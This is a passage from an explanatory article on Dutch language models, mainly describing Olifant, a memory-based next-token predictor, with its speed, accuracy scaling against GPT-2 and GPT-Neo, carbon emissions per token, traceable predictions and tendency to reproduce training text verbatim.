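It is less clear whether the model is also public. TNO planned to release it more widely in the second half of 2026, to researchers as well as paying organisations, and in November the publisher DPG Media was testing it in a newsroom. So far it looks more like a professional tool than a utility for everyone, though a resident who asks Gem about a parking permit may use it without knowing.

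### Olifant, a model that can show its examples

Even with full access to a transformer such as BLOOM, an inspector gets 176 billion numbers, none of which refers to a text. Memory-based learning avoids this problem because it keeps its examples. *Memory-based Language Models* (Van den Bosch, Risco Patón and colleagues, 2025) presents Olifant (Dutch for "elephant"), which applies the method to the same task as GPT. Olifant succeeds WOPR, a word predictor from 2006–2011.

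Olifant reads its training text once and stores each run of four tokens with the token that came next. It keeps these examples in a tree, in which the first branch depends on the last of the four tokens, the second on the one before it, and so on. To predict the next token, the program follows the branches that match the new text. The fastest version, IGTree, stops at the first mismatch and uses the counts it finds there. A second version, TRIBL2, then searches for the most similar examples within the branch it has reached. A third searches the whole memory and takes nearly a second per token, even with a small training text of 100 million tokens. With the same text on ordinary processors, TRIBL2 produces 118 tokens per second and IGTree 739.

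The researchers compared Olifant with two older families of transformers, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and the open GPT-Neo. They measured how often each model's top prediction matched the next token in about half a million tokens of web text. TRIBL2's score rises by roughly 4 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training text. Their fitted formula gives about 30 percent for five billion tokens, near the largest amount they tried. The transformers still did better. *Eco-friendly LLMs*, a master's thesis by one of the co-authors, also found this.

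Above one billion tokens the line seems to steepen to about 7 points for each tenfold increase. If that continued, TRIBL2 would predict 47.7 percent of tokens correctly after training on a trillion, against 39.2 percent on the slower trend. The researchers think the higher figure could match or beat these older GPT models, but that estimate rests on five measurements, and a trillion tokens is about 200 times more than they used. Memory is also a problem, because TRIBL2 needs 53 gigabytes for one billion tokens and 93 for two billion. If each doubling keeps multiplying the requirement by the same factor, a trillion would take about 14 terabytes, and the largest machine they used had eight.

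Energy is where Olifant does best. The researchers measured the electricity each model used and converted it into carbon dioxide:

| Model | Earlier tokens it can use | CO₂ per predicted token |
|---|---|---|
| IGTree | 4 | 0.026 mg |
| TRIBL2 | 4 | 0.128 mg |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,024 | 3.155 mg |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 1,024 | 5.221 mg |

TRIBL2 thus emits about 25 times less than GPT-2 XL. The comparison somewhat overstates TRIBL2's advantage, because every model ran on ordinary processors, and the smallest GPT-2 needed only about a third as much electricity on a graphics chip. If GPT-2 XL saved as much, the advantage would still be about eightfold.

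Van den Bosch and colleagues estimate that training Olifant on as much text as BLOOM would produce 49 kilograms of carbon emissions, about 500 times less than the 24.7 tonnes from training BLOOM. This assumes that emissions keep growing in proportion to the amount of text. The comparison is also a good argument for openness, because BLOOM's emissions are known in some detail, while the researchers who studied BLOOM could only guess that GPT-3's were 502 tonnes.

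Olifant's mistakes are easy to examine. In one test it had to continue a passage ending in "membrane was synthesized". The next word was "through", but TRIBL2 predicted "by". The program can display the twenty stored examples behind this prediction. All of them matched only the last two tokens of the passage, and none was followed by "through". The researchers could also label each example with its source, to show inspectors which document had led to a prediction. Removing a document should be easier as well, since a program could in principle delete its examples from the tree without retraining the whole model.

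The same memory would make newspaper archives difficult to use. TRIBL2 reproduced 82.5 percent of the tokens in a sample of its training text, even when that sample was a small part of 100 million tokens. GPT-NL's builders had to promise publishers that their model would not reproduce its training text this way, and they added technical measures to stop users from extracting articles. A developer who wanted a model to be both traceable and safe for licensed texts would have to limit what it may reproduce.

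Olifant is also very far from a current chatbot. It has not been trained in conversation, and its window of four tokens is too short to hold most questions. Windows of up to sixteen words helped little. On the web text, TRIBL2 assigned zero probability to the actual next token in 37 percent of cases, even after training on 5.5 billion tokens. Van den Bosch and his colleagues compare Olifant's best results with those of GPT-2. They see a use for it inside larger systems, where a fast model that uses little computing power proposes the next few tokens and a large one checks them.
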